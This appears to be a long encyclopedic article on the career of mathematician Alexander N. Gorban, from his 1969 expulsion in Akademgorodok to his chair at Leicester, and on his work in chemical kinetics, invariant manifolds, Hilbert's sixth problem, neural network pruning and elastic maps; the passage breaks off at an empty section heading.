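# Alexander N. Gorban: career and scientific work, from Krasnoyarsk to Leicester

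## Education, posts and honours

Alexander Nikolaevich Gorban (19 April 1952 – 21 September 2025) was a Soviet-trained mathematician. He worked in Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia, for almost three decades and became Professor of Applied Mathematics at the University of Leicester, in England, in 2004. He wrote or co-wrote about 20 books and some 300 other publications, on subjects including catalysis, gas dynamics, bacterial genomes and short-term memory. He is known mainly for methods for simplifying models in chemistry and physics, for work with neural networks and complicated data, and for a technique for correcting the errors of AI systems already in use, which he developed with his Leicester colleague Ivan Tyukin.

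Kinetics is the study of how fast the state of a physical or chemical system changes, and by what steps. To follow a reaction among ten substances, a chemist tracks ten variables, the concentrations c₁ to c₁₀, and writes ten equations of the form dc₁/dt = f₁(c₁, …, c₁₀), each giving the rate of change of one concentration for given values of all ten. Models of burning fuel can have hundreds of variables. Mathematicians treat a list of ten numbers as a point in ten-dimensional space, much as two numbers fix a point on a map, and the point moves as the reaction runs.

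Data can be pictured in the same way. A hospital record with 100 measurements is a point in a space of 100 dimensions, and the records of 5,000 patients form a cloud of 5,000 points. Measurements often depend on one another, so the cloud may lie close to a much simpler surface. The dimension of the data is the number of independent quantities needed to describe each item, which is often smaller than the number of measurements.

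An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the sum and sends the output to other units. Training adjusts the weights until the network's answers on known examples are close to the right ones. The signals inside a working network form a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space of many dimensions.

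### Novosibirsk and Omsk, 1967–1976

Gorban came from Omsk. He spent 1965–66 at the specialised science school of Novosibirsk State University and entered the university's physics department in 1967, at 15. The university was in Akademgorodok, a town the Soviet Academy of Sciences had built for its Siberian institutes. *Мы учились думать* ("We were learning to think"), Zhezhko-Braun's (2016) history of the student movement there, describes the student self-government, open debating clubs and uncensored wall newspapers of the early 1960s, a degree of political freedom that was rare in the Soviet Union and was ending when Gorban arrived.

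On 8 January 1968 a Moscow court began the trial of the writers Yury Galanskov and Alexander Ginzburg, along with Alexei Dobrovolsky and Vera Lashkova. All four had already spent nearly a year in Lefortovo prison. They faced charges of anti-Soviet agitation and propaganda under Article 70 of the Russian criminal code, according to *Galanskov & Ginzburg Trial, Jan 1968* (1968), an item in the first issue of *A Chronicle of Current Events*, an underground bulletin that Soviet dissidents typed and passed from hand to hand.

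On the night of 15–16 January, one week after the trial opened, slogans against it appeared in indelible red paint on university buildings in Akademgorodok. One read "Their crime was honesty", and another demanded an end to closed trials. A KGB captain and two colleagues investigated without result, released the one student the police had arrested, and closed the case.

The authorities reopened the case in the summer of 1969. The *Chronicle*'s *Extrajudicial political persecution* (1969) names Alexander Gorban, Leonid Popov and Yury Meshanin as the three students who then confessed to painting the slogans. Two more confessed to an indirect part. The university learned that the first three would go on trial unless it expelled them. In October the university committee of the Komsomol, the Communist youth league, voted to expel all five from the league and asked the university to expel them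 too. The KGB representative at the meeting said that the severity of the decision surprised him. Students in Popov's faculty voted unanimously that he should stay. Gorban's faculty, physics, held no Komsomol meeting. The university expelled Gorban, Popov and Meshanin, and the three could not enter any institute of higher education for two years.

DAMDID's *Alexander N. Gorban*, a memorial page from a Russian conference on data-intensive research, gives a much milder version, in which he left because he "decided to pursue a different education". The *Chronicle* is better evidence. Its report is dated 31 December 1969, within about three months of the expulsion, and gives names, faculties and the course of the meetings. It was an underground publication that relied on informants and made mistakes (the same issue placed a case from Odessa in Omsk, which a later issue corrected), but an error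 of that size is not enough reason to dismiss so detailed an account. The memorial page may only be describing what came next, since Gorban did switch from physics to mathematics. One of its passages on his research slips into the first person, which suggests that the page is partly based on a text by Gorban. If the sentence about his education also came from that text, Gorban himself may have chosen the milder wording.

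The slogans were also not strictly an action of the Novosibirsk student movement. Viktor Doroshenko, one of its organisers, told Zhezhko-Braun that the organised opposition broke up during the 1967–68 academic year and gave way to individuals and small secret groups, and that the hunt for the slogan-writers no longer concerned the movement as a whole. Meanwhile, the authorities were pursuing an older group. The *Chronicle*'s *Against those who signed letters* (1968) describes a campaign to purge Akademgorodok of scientists and teachers who had signed a protest letter, with hints that they should resign "at their own request" and offers of posts elsewhere in Novosibirsk.

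After the expulsion Gorban spent a year at a vocational technical school, then followed an individual external programme at the Omsk Pedagogical Institute, earning a degree in mathematics in 1973. Unless somebody relaxed the two-year bar, he completed the whole course in about two years at most. His thesis, under the mathematician Vladimir Melamed, was on removable singularities in Banach spaces. A removable singularity is a gap in the definition of a function that can be filled while keeping the function smooth, and a Banach space is a generalisation of ordinary space that may have infinitely many dimensions. From 1973 to 1976 he worked at the Omsk Institute of Transport Engineers, where he published his first papers.

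### Krasnoyarsk

Gorban then moved to Krasnoyarsk and took a permanent post at what became the Institute of Computational Modelling, part of the Siberian Branch of the Academy of Sciences. There he earned both Soviet research degrees, the Candidate of Sciences, which is roughly equivalent to a PhD, and the Doctor of Sciences, which has no counterpart in Britain or the United States. The Doctor of Sciences resembles the German habilitation, and a researcher usually submits for it years after the first degree, based on a substantial body of independent work.

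Gorban received his Candidate's degree in differential equations and mathematical physics in 1980. The prominent mathematicians and physicists Olga Ladyzhenskaya, Mark Krasnosel'skii and George Zaslavsky organised his examination. His thesis, *Slow relaxations and bifurcations of omega-limit sets of dynamical systems*, was about why some systems take unexpectedly long to settle down. An omega-limit set is the set of states that a system keeps approaching in the long run, and a bifurcation is a sudden change in that set after a small change in the conditions. The question arose because chemists had observed such slow transitions in reactions on solid catalysts, and it led to his work on chemical kinetics with Grigoriy Yablonsky and later with his student Ilya Karlin.

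He became head of the institute's Laboratory of Non-Equilibrium Systems in 1989 and received his Doctor of Sciences degree in biophysics in 1990. Although this was a change of field, he had already written a book on natural selection with R. G. Khlebopros, *Demon of Darwin* (1988), and had worked with physicians on how people's bodies adapt to harsh conditions in the Siberian north. In 1993 he received the title of professor, which in Russia is a rank separate from the doctorate. In 1995 he became the institute's deputy director and head of its department of computational mathematics.

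Gorban lectured at Krasnoyarsk State University from 1981 to 1991 and headed the neuroinformatics department at the city's State Technical University from 1993 to 2006. Neuroinformatics is the Russian name for the study of neural networks and their uses. His first book on training such networks appeared in 1990, and he later built medical applications with the physician D. A. Rossiev. Danil Prokhorov, who became a researcher at Toyota in Michigan, read the 1990 book as a student. Prokhorov (2023) recalled it in a letter nominating Gorban for the board of the International Neural Network Society (INNS). According to a CV that accompanied the letter, Gorban had supervised 36 PhD theses, five Russian doctorates and two habilitations.

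### Leicester and the years abroad

Gorban began visiting Western research institutes before he left Krasnoyarsk. He was a Clay Scholar at the Clay Mathematics Institute in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 2000, and worked at ETH Zürich in 2003–04. He also spent time at the Courant Institute in New York, the Institut des Hautes Études Scientifiques (IHES) at Bures-sur-Yvette, near Paris, and the Isaac Newton Institute in Cambridge, England. According to DAMDID, he had his own research programme at each of the mathematical institutes. The 2023 CV lists him as a visiting professor and research scholar at Clay, IHES, Courant and Newton, a more modest description that is probably more accurate.

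In 2004 he took the chair of applied mathematics at Leicester and became director of its Mathematical Modelling Centre. The centre's successor was called the Centre for Artificial Intelligence, Data Analytics and Modelling, a change of name that matches the shift in his own research. By 2017 much of the group's work concerned data. The University of Leicester's *MMC Projects* lists a study of deaths among trauma patients and a nomination for a research impact award for "Pattern Recognition in Big Data", shared by Gorban, Tyukin, Jeremy Levesley, Evgeny Mirkes and Andrey Mudrov.

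According to his 2023 CV, Gorban was lead academic on two Knowledge Transfer Partnerships, British grants that place university research inside companies, together worth about £300,000. He was also a co-investigator on a £1 million project that applied AI to archaeology and a project worth about £350,000 that aimed to predict how patients would rate their own health.

### The last posts

By 2020 Gorban was also working at Lobachevsky University in Nizhny Novgorod, east of Moscow. According to the university, he led a project there on reliable and logically transparent AI from 2020 to 2022. He also used a "megagrant", a large Russian government award, to set up a laboratory for analysing high-dimensional data. He did this work while holding his chair at Leicester, which had also overlapped with his work in the Krasnoyarsk department until 2006.

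His other late posts are harder to date. DAMDID lists him, without starting dates, as a professor at Central University, a private university in Moscow, and a leading researcher at both Lobachevsky University and the Moscow-based Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (AIRI). It also mentions work at King's College London, without a date or job title.

Sources from 2024 still list Gorban at the University of Leicester. The programme for his Moscow lecture of 17 May 2024, *Data dimensionality and Stochastic separation theorems*, gives Leicester as his only affiliation. The INNS profile *Alexander Gorban*, which lists him as a Governor-at-Large for 2024, also gives only Leicester and describes him as a professor and centre director there. After his death, the university's *Obituaries* listed him as "Professor of Applied Mathematics", without the "former" or "emeritus" it attaches to many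 of the other academics.

Gorban most likely kept his Leicester title until late in his life, perhaps until his death, while he took on more appointments in Russia. His listed affiliations are weak evidence of what else he was doing. His 2023 CV lists no post at Lobachevsky University, although he had by then led a three-year project there. A 2024 profile that mentions only Leicester therefore doesn't rule out a post in Moscow that year. It is unclear when his two Moscow posts began or how he divided his time.

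### Honours and memorials

Gorban's earlier honours were mostly for his work in physics and chemistry. After the Clay appointment, he received the Prigogine medal in 2003 for work in non-equilibrium thermodynamics, the study of heat, energy and matter in systems that have not reached equilibrium. The medal is named after Ilya Prigogine, the Belgian chemist who won a Nobel Prize for research in that field. In 2010 Gorban held a research fellowship at the Isaac Newton Institute. At MaCKIE-2015, a conference in Ghent on mathematics in chemical kinetics, he received a lifetime achievement award for his contributions to chemical and biochemical kinetics.

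In 2017 the Russian Association of Neuroinformatics and the organisers of its annual conference named Gorban a "Pioneer of Russian Neuroinformatics" for his research from 1987 to 1999 on training neural networks faster and extracting explicit, readable knowledge from data. According to his CV, he was the first to receive the title. In 2020 he gave an invited plenary talk at the IEEE World Congress on Computational Intelligence, one of the main international meetings on neural networks and related methods, and presented some of his results with Tyukin on correcting AI errors. Prokhorov highlighted the same line of research when he nominated Gorban for the INNS board in September 2023.

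Lobachevsky University made him an honorary doctor for his part in organising and developing its research on AI. The announcement is undated but probably appeared between August 2023 and his death in September 2025. It gives him more than 5,600 citations in Scopus, a database of scholarly publications, compared with 5,031 in August 2023 and 5,774 on the memorial page.

Google Scholar, which covers a wider range of publications, listed 16,260 citations for him in August 2023 and an h-index of 61, meaning that 61 of his works had at least 61 citations each. The figures on his memorial page are 17,844 and 65. These figures combine his work on catalysts, genomes and neural networks, fields with very different citation practices, so they are a poor guide to the importance of his work in any one field.

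Gorban died unexpectedly on 21 September 2025, aged 73. The organisers of the DAMDID-2026 conference dedicated it to his memory, calling him a "colleague, friend, and teacher".

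## Simplifying models of chemical reactions and gases

### Why some reactions settle slowly

When Gorban began his 1980 thesis, chemists disagreed about why some catalytic reactions settled so slowly. Some suspected an additional slow process, such as diffusion or a phase transition. Others thought the reaction's own equations could account for the delay. No general theory of settling times existed to resolve the disagreement, so Gorban developed one.

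*Singularities of Transition Processes in Dynamical Systems*, Gorban's later account in English, opens with two simple ways a delay can arise. In one, a quantity x between −1 and 1 obeys dx/dt = x² − 1. It can rest at either end, but only x = −1 is stable. If x starts just below 1, x² − 1 is almost zero, so x hardly moves at first. Starting 100 times closer to 1 adds about 2.3 units of time to the delay, which therefore has no upper limit.

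The other example is dx/dt = (a + x²)(x² − 1), where a is an adjustable condition such as temperature. For small positive a, a system that starts at x between 0 and 1 slows down near x = 0 and takes about π/√a to pass it, which is 31 time units for a = 0.01 and 314 for a = 0.0001. It then settles at x = −1. At a = 0, a new resting point appears at x = 0, and the system stops there instead. The final state therefore jumps from −1 to 0, and the long delays occur just before the jump.

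Gorban proved that this link is general. His result concerns the time a system takes to first come within a chosen small distance of its omega-limit set, its long-run states. If the possible states and conditions form a closed and bounded range, this time can grow without limit if and only if the limit set jumps somewhere. A jump means that arbitrarily small changes in the starting state or the conditions move the whole limit set at least a certain distance away. The time until a system comes close and stays close can also grow without limit for other reasons, for example when a path leaves a resting point and later returns to it.

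The theory shows that a reaction can be slow without any hidden diffusion or phase transition. It cannot determine which explanation is right for a particular catalyst, and its theorems are too general to predict the length of a delay from measured reaction rates.

Gorban worked on catalysis with Grigoriy Yablonsky, a specialist in the kinetics of catalytic reactions. In these reactions, gas molecules attach to free places on a solid surface, react there and leave. A model tracks the share of the surface that each substance occupies. It can have several steady states under the same conditions, so the reaction can jump from one to another. The two men wrote *Kinetic Models of Catalytic Reactions* (1991) with V. I. Bykov and V. I. Elokhin. Gorban and Yablonsky later studied detailed balance, the principle that at equilibrium every step of a reaction runs equally fast forwards and backwards.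 In 2011 they published an extended form of it for reactions in which some steps practically never run backwards.

### The method of invariant manifolds

Many systems also have parts that settle very quickly, and a modeller can use this to reduce the number of variables. A small example has two:

dx/dt = −x

dy/dt = (x − y)/ε

Here x decays by itself and y moves towards x, faster when ε is smaller. The usual shortcut is to assume that y already equals x and keep only the first equation. But x keeps falling, so y always lags a little behind it.

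Suppose instead that the system moves along a line y = kx. The first equation then requires dy/dt = k·dx/dt = −kx, while the second gives dy/dt = (x − kx)/ε. The two agree only if −k = (1 − k)/ε, which means that

k = 1/(1 − ε).

For ε = 0.1, k is about 1.11, so y stays about 11% above x. If the system starts off the line, its vertical distance from the line shrinks as e^(−10t), while x shrinks as e^(−t). At t = 0.5, less than 1% of the distance is left, but x is still at 61% of its starting value. The line is a slow invariant manifold, which is a curve or surface of states that a system approaches quickly and then moves along slowly without leaving.

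Gorban developed a general method for finding such surfaces with his student Ilya Karlin, later a professor at ETH Zürich. Gorban and Karlin (2013), in *Hilbert's 6th Problem*, describe it in a long review that the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society* printed in 2014. Let z be the full state of the system and J(z) its rate of change. Let M stand for the few variables to be kept, and F(M) for the point on the surface that belongs to M. The surface is invariant if

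J(F(M)) = F′(M) · dM/dt,

where dM/dt is the rate at which M changes in the full system at that point. The left side is the actual motion of the full system. The right side is the motion of a point that stays on the surface while M changes. In words, the motion of the full system, taken at any point of the surface, must be tangent to it. In the example, M is x, F(x) is the point (x, kx) and F′(x) is (1, k).

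The condition has too many solutions because every path of the system satisfies it. Mathematicians therefore start from a sensible guess, such as y = x, and correct it. In the example, the condition can be written as k = 1 + εk. Putting k = 1 into the right-hand side gives 1.1, putting in 1.1 gives 1.11, and so on towards the exact value. Each round adds another power of ε. The standard method for gases, which David Enskog and Sydney Chapman introduced around 1916, builds its answer in a similar way.

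Gorban and Karlin mostly used Newton's method instead. They measured how far the current surface was from satisfying the condition, replaced the condition near that surface with a linear equation, solved it and repeated the process. In the two-variable example the equation is already linear, so one step gives the exact answer. In harder problems the method has the advantage of not requiring a small ε.

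The corrected surface is usually still only approximate, so the motion of the full system points slightly off it, and the modeller has to choose how to project that motion back. Thermodynamics, the field of Gorban's Prigogine medal, limits this choice, because a poor projection can give a reduced model in which an isolated gas loses entropy, contrary to the second law. Researchers had met this problem with a standard approximation for shock waves, which treats the gas inside the shock as a mixture of the gases on either side. Several projections they tried gave negative entropy production at some points. Gorban and Karlin showed that exactly one projection avoids this for every system that obeys the second law, even if the surface is a rough guess. Their construction fails only where movement along the surface does not change the entropy to first order.

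The idea of looking for an invariant surface is much older than Gorban and Karlin's work. Aleksandr Lyapunov studied the condition for such a surface in his 1892 thesis, and Henry McKean stated it clearly for gases in 1965. Gorban and Karlin contributed a practical way to solve it and a projection that keeps the reduced model physically sensible. Gorban later used elastic maps to look for a few variables underlying many in data that come without equations.

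### Hilbert's sixth problem

In 1900 the German mathematician David Hilbert presented a list of problems for the new century. In the sixth, he called for an axiomatic treatment of physics, including a rigorous account of the steps that lead "from the atomistic view to the laws of motion of continua".

Physicists can describe a gas at three levels of detail. At the most detailed level, particles move and collide according to Newton's laws. Ludwig Boltzmann's equation of 1872 replaces the particles with a function that gives the number of particles near each position and velocity. The equations of fluid flow keep only quantities such as density, velocity and temperature. Euler's equations describe a fluid without internal friction, and the Navier–Stokes equations add viscosity.

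Gorban and Karlin treated the derivation of fluid equations from Boltzmann's equation as a search for a slow invariant manifold on which the fluid variables determine everything else. The counterpart of ε is the Knudsen number, which is the mean free path (the average distance a particle travels between collisions) divided by the scale of the flow. Chapman and Enskog's method gives Euler's equations first and the Navier–Stokes equations after one correction, but further corrections can make the approximation worse.

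The two men studied this failure in a model simple enough to solve exactly. It has a pressure p, a velocity u and a stress σ, which vary along one direction:

∂p/∂t = −(5/3) ∂u/∂x

∂u/∂t = −∂p/∂x − ∂σ/∂x

∂σ/∂t = −(4/3) ∂u/∂x − σ/ε

The stress is the fast variable, like y in the earlier example. Every sound wave in this model dies away, but the Chapman–Enskog method with three corrections predicts that sufficiently short waves will grow.

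In 1996 Gorban and Karlin published the exact sum of the series of corrections, which removed the false growth. The number q measures how short a wave is, with q = 1 for a wave roughly a few mean free paths long. At q = 0.2 the exact equations give a damping rate of 0.026, and Navier–Stokes gives 0.027. At q = 1 the exact rate is 0.20, and the Navier–Stokes rate is 0.67. The Navier–Stokes rate for sound waves rises with the square of q, while the exact rate levels off at 2/9. Newton's method, starting from Euler's equations, gave stable waves after one step and a nearly exact damping curve after two.

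In a more detailed model with 13 quantities, the invariant surface disappears for very short waves. But it seemed to persist in calculations with another more detailed model, the linear BGK equation, which simplifies Boltzmann's treatment of collisions. *Exact Hydrodynamic Manifolds for the Linear Boltzmann BGK Equation I* (2023) continues the search for exact surfaces in that equation.

In their review, Gorban and Karlin asked whether a kinetic equation contains a fluid description, whether that description has the familiar Euler or Navier–Stokes form, and whether solutions approach it. They answered "sometimes", "not always" and "possibly". They considered the problem "not completely solved in its kinetic part", but expected mathematicians to prove that an invariant surface exists for Boltzmann's equation under suitable conditions. The exact results are strong evidence about the models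 but much weaker evidence about Boltzmann's equation, for which Gorban and Karlin had only a first Newton correction.

The work reached a wider audience through Natalie Wolchover's article "Famous Fluid Equations Are Incomplete" in Quanta Magazine (2015). The article centred on the American mathematician Marshall Slemrod, who had noticed that one term in Gorban and Karlin's exact solution acts like capillarity, the effect that makes some liquids rise in a straw. He argued that the particle description of a gas leads to the Korteweg equations, which include capillarity, instead of the Navier–Stokes equations. The headline overstated the evidence, because nobody had extended the result to the full Boltzmann equation, as Wolchover noted. Slemrod told Quanta that Navier–Stokes works very well for the air in a room but becomes less accurate in near-vacuum conditions.

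Gorban told Wolchover that Slemrod had "very solid arguments" for the wider use of Korteweg's equations. He and Karlin had been more careful in their review, where they found it plausible that capillarity-like terms appear in general but thought the true equations were probably much more complicated than Korteweg's.

### From colliding particles to fluids

According to DAMDID, Hilbert's sixth problem "has been solved in a narrow sense", and Gorban and Karlin's papers of 1989 to 2014 showed that the passage from kinetics to fluids is not always possible. Gorban and Karlin never claimed to have solved the problem, though this wording could suggest that they had. When they wrote their review, even the step from Newton's laws to Boltzmann's equation was largely open. The best general result was Oscar Lanford's theorem of 1975, which covers only a small fraction of the average time between a particle's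 collisions. In ordinary air, that average is around a billionth of a second.

Yu Deng, Zaher Hani and Xiao Ma removed this time limit in 2024 for hard spheres in unbounded space. In *Hilbert's sixth problem* (2025), they extended the proof to a box with periodic boundaries, where a particle that leaves on one side re-enters on the other. The main difficulty is that Boltzmann's equation treats colliding particles as independent, but particles that have already collided with each other are not. They broke complicated collision histories into small pieces and showed that the effect of repeated collisions vanishes as the spheres shrink. Their result holds for as long as Boltzmann's equation has a suitably smooth solution. They then combined it with existing theorems on the second step to obtain the compressible Euler equations and the incompressible Navier–Stokes equations with a term for heat.

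Deng received a Fields Medal in 2026, partly for this work. In a tribute, *On particles and waves*, Kenig (2026) wrote that the proofs carry out the limits Hilbert described for a rarefied gas of hard spheres. Bodineau, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *Derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard-sphere dynamics*, also recognise the achievement, but point out that the fluid results require very smooth flows, which excludes shock waves, and that a direct derivation for denser fluids is "far from being understood". Pulvirenti and Simonella (2026), in *Some Considerations on the Fluid-Dynamical Limit of Particle Systems*, call the derivation of Euler's equations a landmark, the first from particles in three dimensions. They add that it yields only the pressure law of a perfect gas, whereas the pressure of a real fluid depends on the forces between its particles.

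The gas must also be extremely thin. The theorem of Deng and colleagues requires the collision rate to stay well below √(log|log d|), up to a constant, where d is the diameter of a sphere relative to the box. Even for d = 10⁻¹⁰⁰, this expression is only about 2.3.

It is therefore fair to call the problem "solved in a narrow sense" today if that means for smooth flows of a dilute hard-sphere gas, but the credit belongs to Deng, Hani and Ma and to the mathematicians whose theorems they used. Hilbert's wider request for axioms remains open, and the historian Leo Corry complained to Quanta Magazine that the debate about particles and fluids had neglected it. Gorban returned to it in a 2019 article, and DAMDID lists provable models in physics, and the use of AI to search for them, among the aims of continuing research.

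The two lines of work mostly address different questions. Deng and colleagues let the collision rate grow without limit, so the mean free path becomes negligible compared with the size of the flow. Gorban and Karlin kept the ratio of these two lengths fixed and looked for the exact fluid equations at that ratio. In the two-variable example, the first approach lets ε shrink to zero, where k = 1 and the shortcut y = x becomes exact. The second keeps ε at 0.1 and gives k = 1.11. Gorban and Karlin's question matters in practice for spacecraft re-entering the atmosphere and for gas in microscopic channels. In *A unified gas-kinetic framework from Boltzmann to Navier-Stokes scales*, Guo, Xu and Zhu (2025) name both as cases in which a single flow can span several regimes, including one where Navier–Stokes loses accuracy.

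In 1980, Russel Caflisch proved that, as the mean free path shrinks to zero, smooth solutions of Boltzmann's equation approach the compressible Euler equations even at ordinary flow speeds, until shocks form. Deng and colleagues rely on this theorem. It contradicts Gorban and Karlin's statement in their review that the Euler and Navier–Stokes equations are the proper limit of Boltzmann's equation only for extremely slow flows with tiny variations. Their statement was too strong as a claim about the limit, although it is reasonable for gases in which the mean free path is not negligible.

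## Neural networks and the analysis of complex data

### Training and pruning networks in Krasnoyarsk

Gorban began working on neural networks around 1987, shortly before his first papers with Karlin on gases. Interest in networks was reviving at the time. Researchers had known since the 1960s that a network with a single layer of adjustable weights cannot learn some simple tasks, but they had lacked a widely known way to train networks with several layers.

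To train a network, a program has to find out how much a small change in each weight would change the error. The obvious way is to adjust one weight at a time and run the network again, which takes 1,000 extra runs for 1,000 weights. Backpropagation gives all the answers in a single pass from the output back to the input. Suppose a tiny network has the input x = 1 and the weights v = 2 and w = 0.5. It computes h = (vx)² = 4 and then the output y = wh = 2. If the right answer is 1, the squared error E = (y − 1)² is 1. The backward pass gives

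dE/dy = 2(y − 1) = 2

dE/dw = 2 · h = 8

dE/dh = 2 · w = 1

dE/dv = 1 · 2vx² = 4

Raising either weight would increase the error, so training lowers both. The 2 from the first line appears in two later lines, and in a large network each such intermediate result is reused for many weights. In *Neuroinformatics*, an essay from about 1999, Gorban wrote that calculating all the derivatives takes about three times as much computation as running the network once, however many weights there are. He thought it misleading to treat backpropagation only as a training rule, because the same pass gives the derivatives of any quantity a network computes.

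Gorban did not invent backpropagation. In the essay, he credited two works from 1986 with ending a long series of rediscoveries of the method. One was by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams, who made it famous. The other was a 20-page preprint by S. I. Bartsev and V. A. Okhonin, published by the Institute of Physics in Krasnoyarsk. Judging by the dates, Bartsev and Okhonin seem to have worked independently of the other three, but Gorban was their colleague, so he was not a neutral witness.

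Paul Werbos had described backpropagation before either pair of authors, in his 1974 Harvard thesis. Yasnitsky (2019), in *О приоритете Советской науки в области нейроинформатики* ("On the priority of Soviet science in neuroinformatics"), claims priority for the engineer Alexander Galushkin and two co-authors, who published work on training multilayer networks in 1972. But he accepts that their algorithm differed from the American one mainly in how it calculated the derivatives. This weakens his claim considerably, because backpropagation is valuable for calculating those derivatives efficiently.

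Gorban's 1990 book, *Training Neural Networks*, came four years after the method became well known. Its more distinctive contribution was pruning. A trained network usually has many more connections than it needs, and a person cannot read a rule from thousands of weights. Gorban removed unneeded parts, retrained the network and repeated this until what remained was simple enough to read.

The derivatives help to choose what to remove, because a derivative multiplied by a small change in the weight gives a rough estimate of the change in error. But after successful training the derivative of the total error is close to zero for every weight, as gains on some examples cancel losses on others. Yann LeCun and two colleagues used second derivatives instead in a pruning method published in 1990. Gorban averaged the sizes of the first derivatives during training, ignoring their signs, which he considered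 much faster and less computationally demanding. He wondered why Western researchers did not do the same, but Michael Mozer and Paul Smolensky had published a pruning method that used first derivatives in 1989, partly to find readable rules. Gorban may well have reached the idea independently.

By the late 1990s Gorban's group could remove inputs, units and individual connections from a neural network, limit the number of connections into each unit, and round the weights to a few fixed values. They then replaced the smooth function in each unit with a simple threshold and described the meaning of each unit in words, layer by layer. Networks with the same initial design and data often ended up with different rules. Gorban did not see this as a defect, but it means that a readable rule is only one of several that fit the data, so a doctor cannot assume that it describes the cause of a disease.

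The group's main applications were in medicine. Gorban, the physician Dmitry Rossiev and a team of doctors built systems to help diagnose acute abdominal pain, choose treatment for a disease of the arteries and predict complications in pregnancy. *Neural networks for forecasting of myocardial infarction complications* (Rossiev, Golovenkin and colleagues, 1995) describes another system, which forecast four kinds of heart attack complication in hospital patients and continued to learn from new cases.

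In 2020, Golovenkin, Gorban and colleagues released *Myocardial infarction complications Database*, which contains the records of 1,700 patients, collected in Krasnoyarsk from 1992 to 1995. These records probably overlap with the cases used for the earlier system. The UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public collection of data for testing algorithms, lists 111 possible inputs and 12 outcomes for each patient. A forecast can use what doctors knew on admission or at the end of each of the first three days. The timing matters because a program given the third day's treatment may only be detecting that the doctors had already noticed a problem.

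According to DAMDID, the group's software became widely used in Russia, especially in medicine. The page gives no accuracy figures for any of the systems, and wide use is weak evidence that they forecast well.

Evgeny Mirkes, a Krasnoyarsk colleague who later worked with Gorban at Leicester, published a proposed standard for neural computers in 1998. Gorban thought that building the network for such a machine was easy, and that standardising how data are prepared and problems are stated was harder. In 2019 Gorban, Mirkes and Tyukin returned to simplifying networks with a face-recognition task they called the "backyard dog". The network only has to recognise the members of one family and raise an alarm at strangers, so it needs far fewer layers than a general system.

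### The 1998 approximation theorem

Gorban also studied what neural networks can compute in principle. In 1989, George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik and two colleagues proved that networks whose units use S-shaped functions can approximate any continuous function. Gorban's *Approximation of Continuous Functions of Several Variables* (1998) showed that the units' functions can have almost any shape.

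His theorem concerns any continuous function f of one variable whose graph is not a straight line. Finite combinations of constants and the variables x₁, …, xₙ, built by addition, multiplication by a number, and repeated use of f, can approximate any continuous function F(x₁, …, xₙ) as closely as desired over any closed and bounded range of inputs. Wunsch and Gorban (1998), in *The General Approximation Theorem*, conclude that the function in a network's units "must be nonlinear - and nothing else".

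The main step in the proof is to make a square out of f. If f is smooth and curves at a point a, then

[f(a + hx) + f(a − hx) − 2f(a)] / h²

is close to a fixed multiple of x² when h is small. For f(x) = eˣ, a = 0 and h = 0.1, the formula gives 1.001, 4.013 and 9.068 at x = 1, 2 and 3, close to 1, 4 and 9. If f is not smooth, a preliminary step produces a smooth function from it. Squares then give products, because pq = ½[(p + q)² − p² − q²], and sums of products give all polynomials. Mathematicians already knew that polynomials can approximate any continuous function on such a range.

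The theorem sets no limit on the number of units or layers, and it does not guarantee that training will find suitable weights or that a network fitted to a limited set of examples will be right about new ones. The formula above also presents a practical difficulty, because a more accurate square needs a smaller h and therefore larger weights whose effects almost cancel. In his essay, Gorban described a procedure that adds units one at a time, training each to reduce the remaining error while the earlier ones stay fixed. He wrote that the mean squared error tends to zero, but the procedure also sets no limit on the number of units, and it requires successful training at every step.

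The repeated use of f is essential because, if f(x) = x², a network with one layer of these units can compute only quadratic functions, while deeper networks can build higher powers. Moshe Leshno and three colleagues had proved in 1993 that one layer is enough for any continuous f that is not a polynomial. For ordinary functions of several variables, Gorban's theorem therefore adds the polynomial case and a short, general proof.

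### Elastic maps and branching graphs

Most of this work required examples with known answers. To explore data without known answers, Gorban developed elastic maps with his student Andrei Zinovyev, who later headed a cancer research group at the Institut Curie in Paris. An elastic map is a flexible grid that a program fits to a cloud of data points.

The grid consists of nodes y₁, y₂, …, which lie in the same space as the data. The program moves them to make the following quantity as small as possible:

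U = Σ|x − y(x)|² + λ Σ|yᵢ − yⱼ|² + μ Σ|yᵢ − 2yⱼ + yₖ|²

The first sum runs over the data points x and measures how far each lies from its nearest node, y(x). The λ term adds up the squared lengths of the links between neighbouring nodes, so it penalises stretching. The μ term penalises bending. It runs over sets of three consecutive nodes and is zero when the middle one lies halfway between the other two.

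In a small example, a row of three nodes is fitted to data points at (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0). With no stiffness (μ = 0) and no resistance to stretching (λ = 0), the nodes sit on the points. Raising μ to 0.5 lowers the middle node to a height of 0.5 and lifts the outer two to 0.25, so the bump shrinks to a quarter of its size. As μ grows further, the row approaches a straight line at height ⅓, the average height of the data. With μ = 0 and λ = 1, the row shrinks to half its width, and with a very large λ it collapses towards a single point.

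A soft grid can follow random errors in the data, while a stiff one can miss real curves. Users should therefore check that a pattern still appears with other reasonable values of λ and μ. For large data sets, the program assigns each point to its nearest node, solves a set of linear equations for the best node positions and repeats. U never rises, but the process can stop at a poor solution, so users often begin with a stiff grid and soften it gradually. They can then flatten the sheet and view records with 100 measurements each as points on a two-dimensional map.

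A sheet describes branching data poorly, so Gorban and Zinovyev extended the method to principal graphs, which can have forks. The program starts with a very simple graph and grows it by a few rules, such as attaching a new node or inserting one in the middle of a link. They called such a set of rules a "topological grammar". At each step the program tries the possible changes, refits the graph and keeps the change that gives the lowest elastic energy.

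Biologists needed a method of this kind for single-cell data. Modern instruments can measure the activity of about 20,000 genes in each of thousands of cells, but they usually destroy the cell, so researchers cannot follow it as it develops. Instead, they collect cells at different stages and try to arrange them along the paths of development, which fork when cells begin to specialise.

STREAM, a program that Gorban, Zinovyev and 13 colleagues presented in *Nature Communications* in 2019, fits a branching graph to such data and places each cell along a branch. In data on developing blood cells, it recovered branches that matched known cell lineages. This was a useful check, though a weaker test than predicting an unknown branch and confirming it in the laboratory. A cell's position on the graph is also only an inferred stage of development, not its measured age.

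In 2020 Gorban, Zinovyev, Mirkes and others applied the same approach to the Krasnoyarsk heart-attack records. They treated each patient as a point and looked for branching courses of the disease. Here too, the order came mostly from comparing different patients rather than following each one for a long time.

### Correlations under stress

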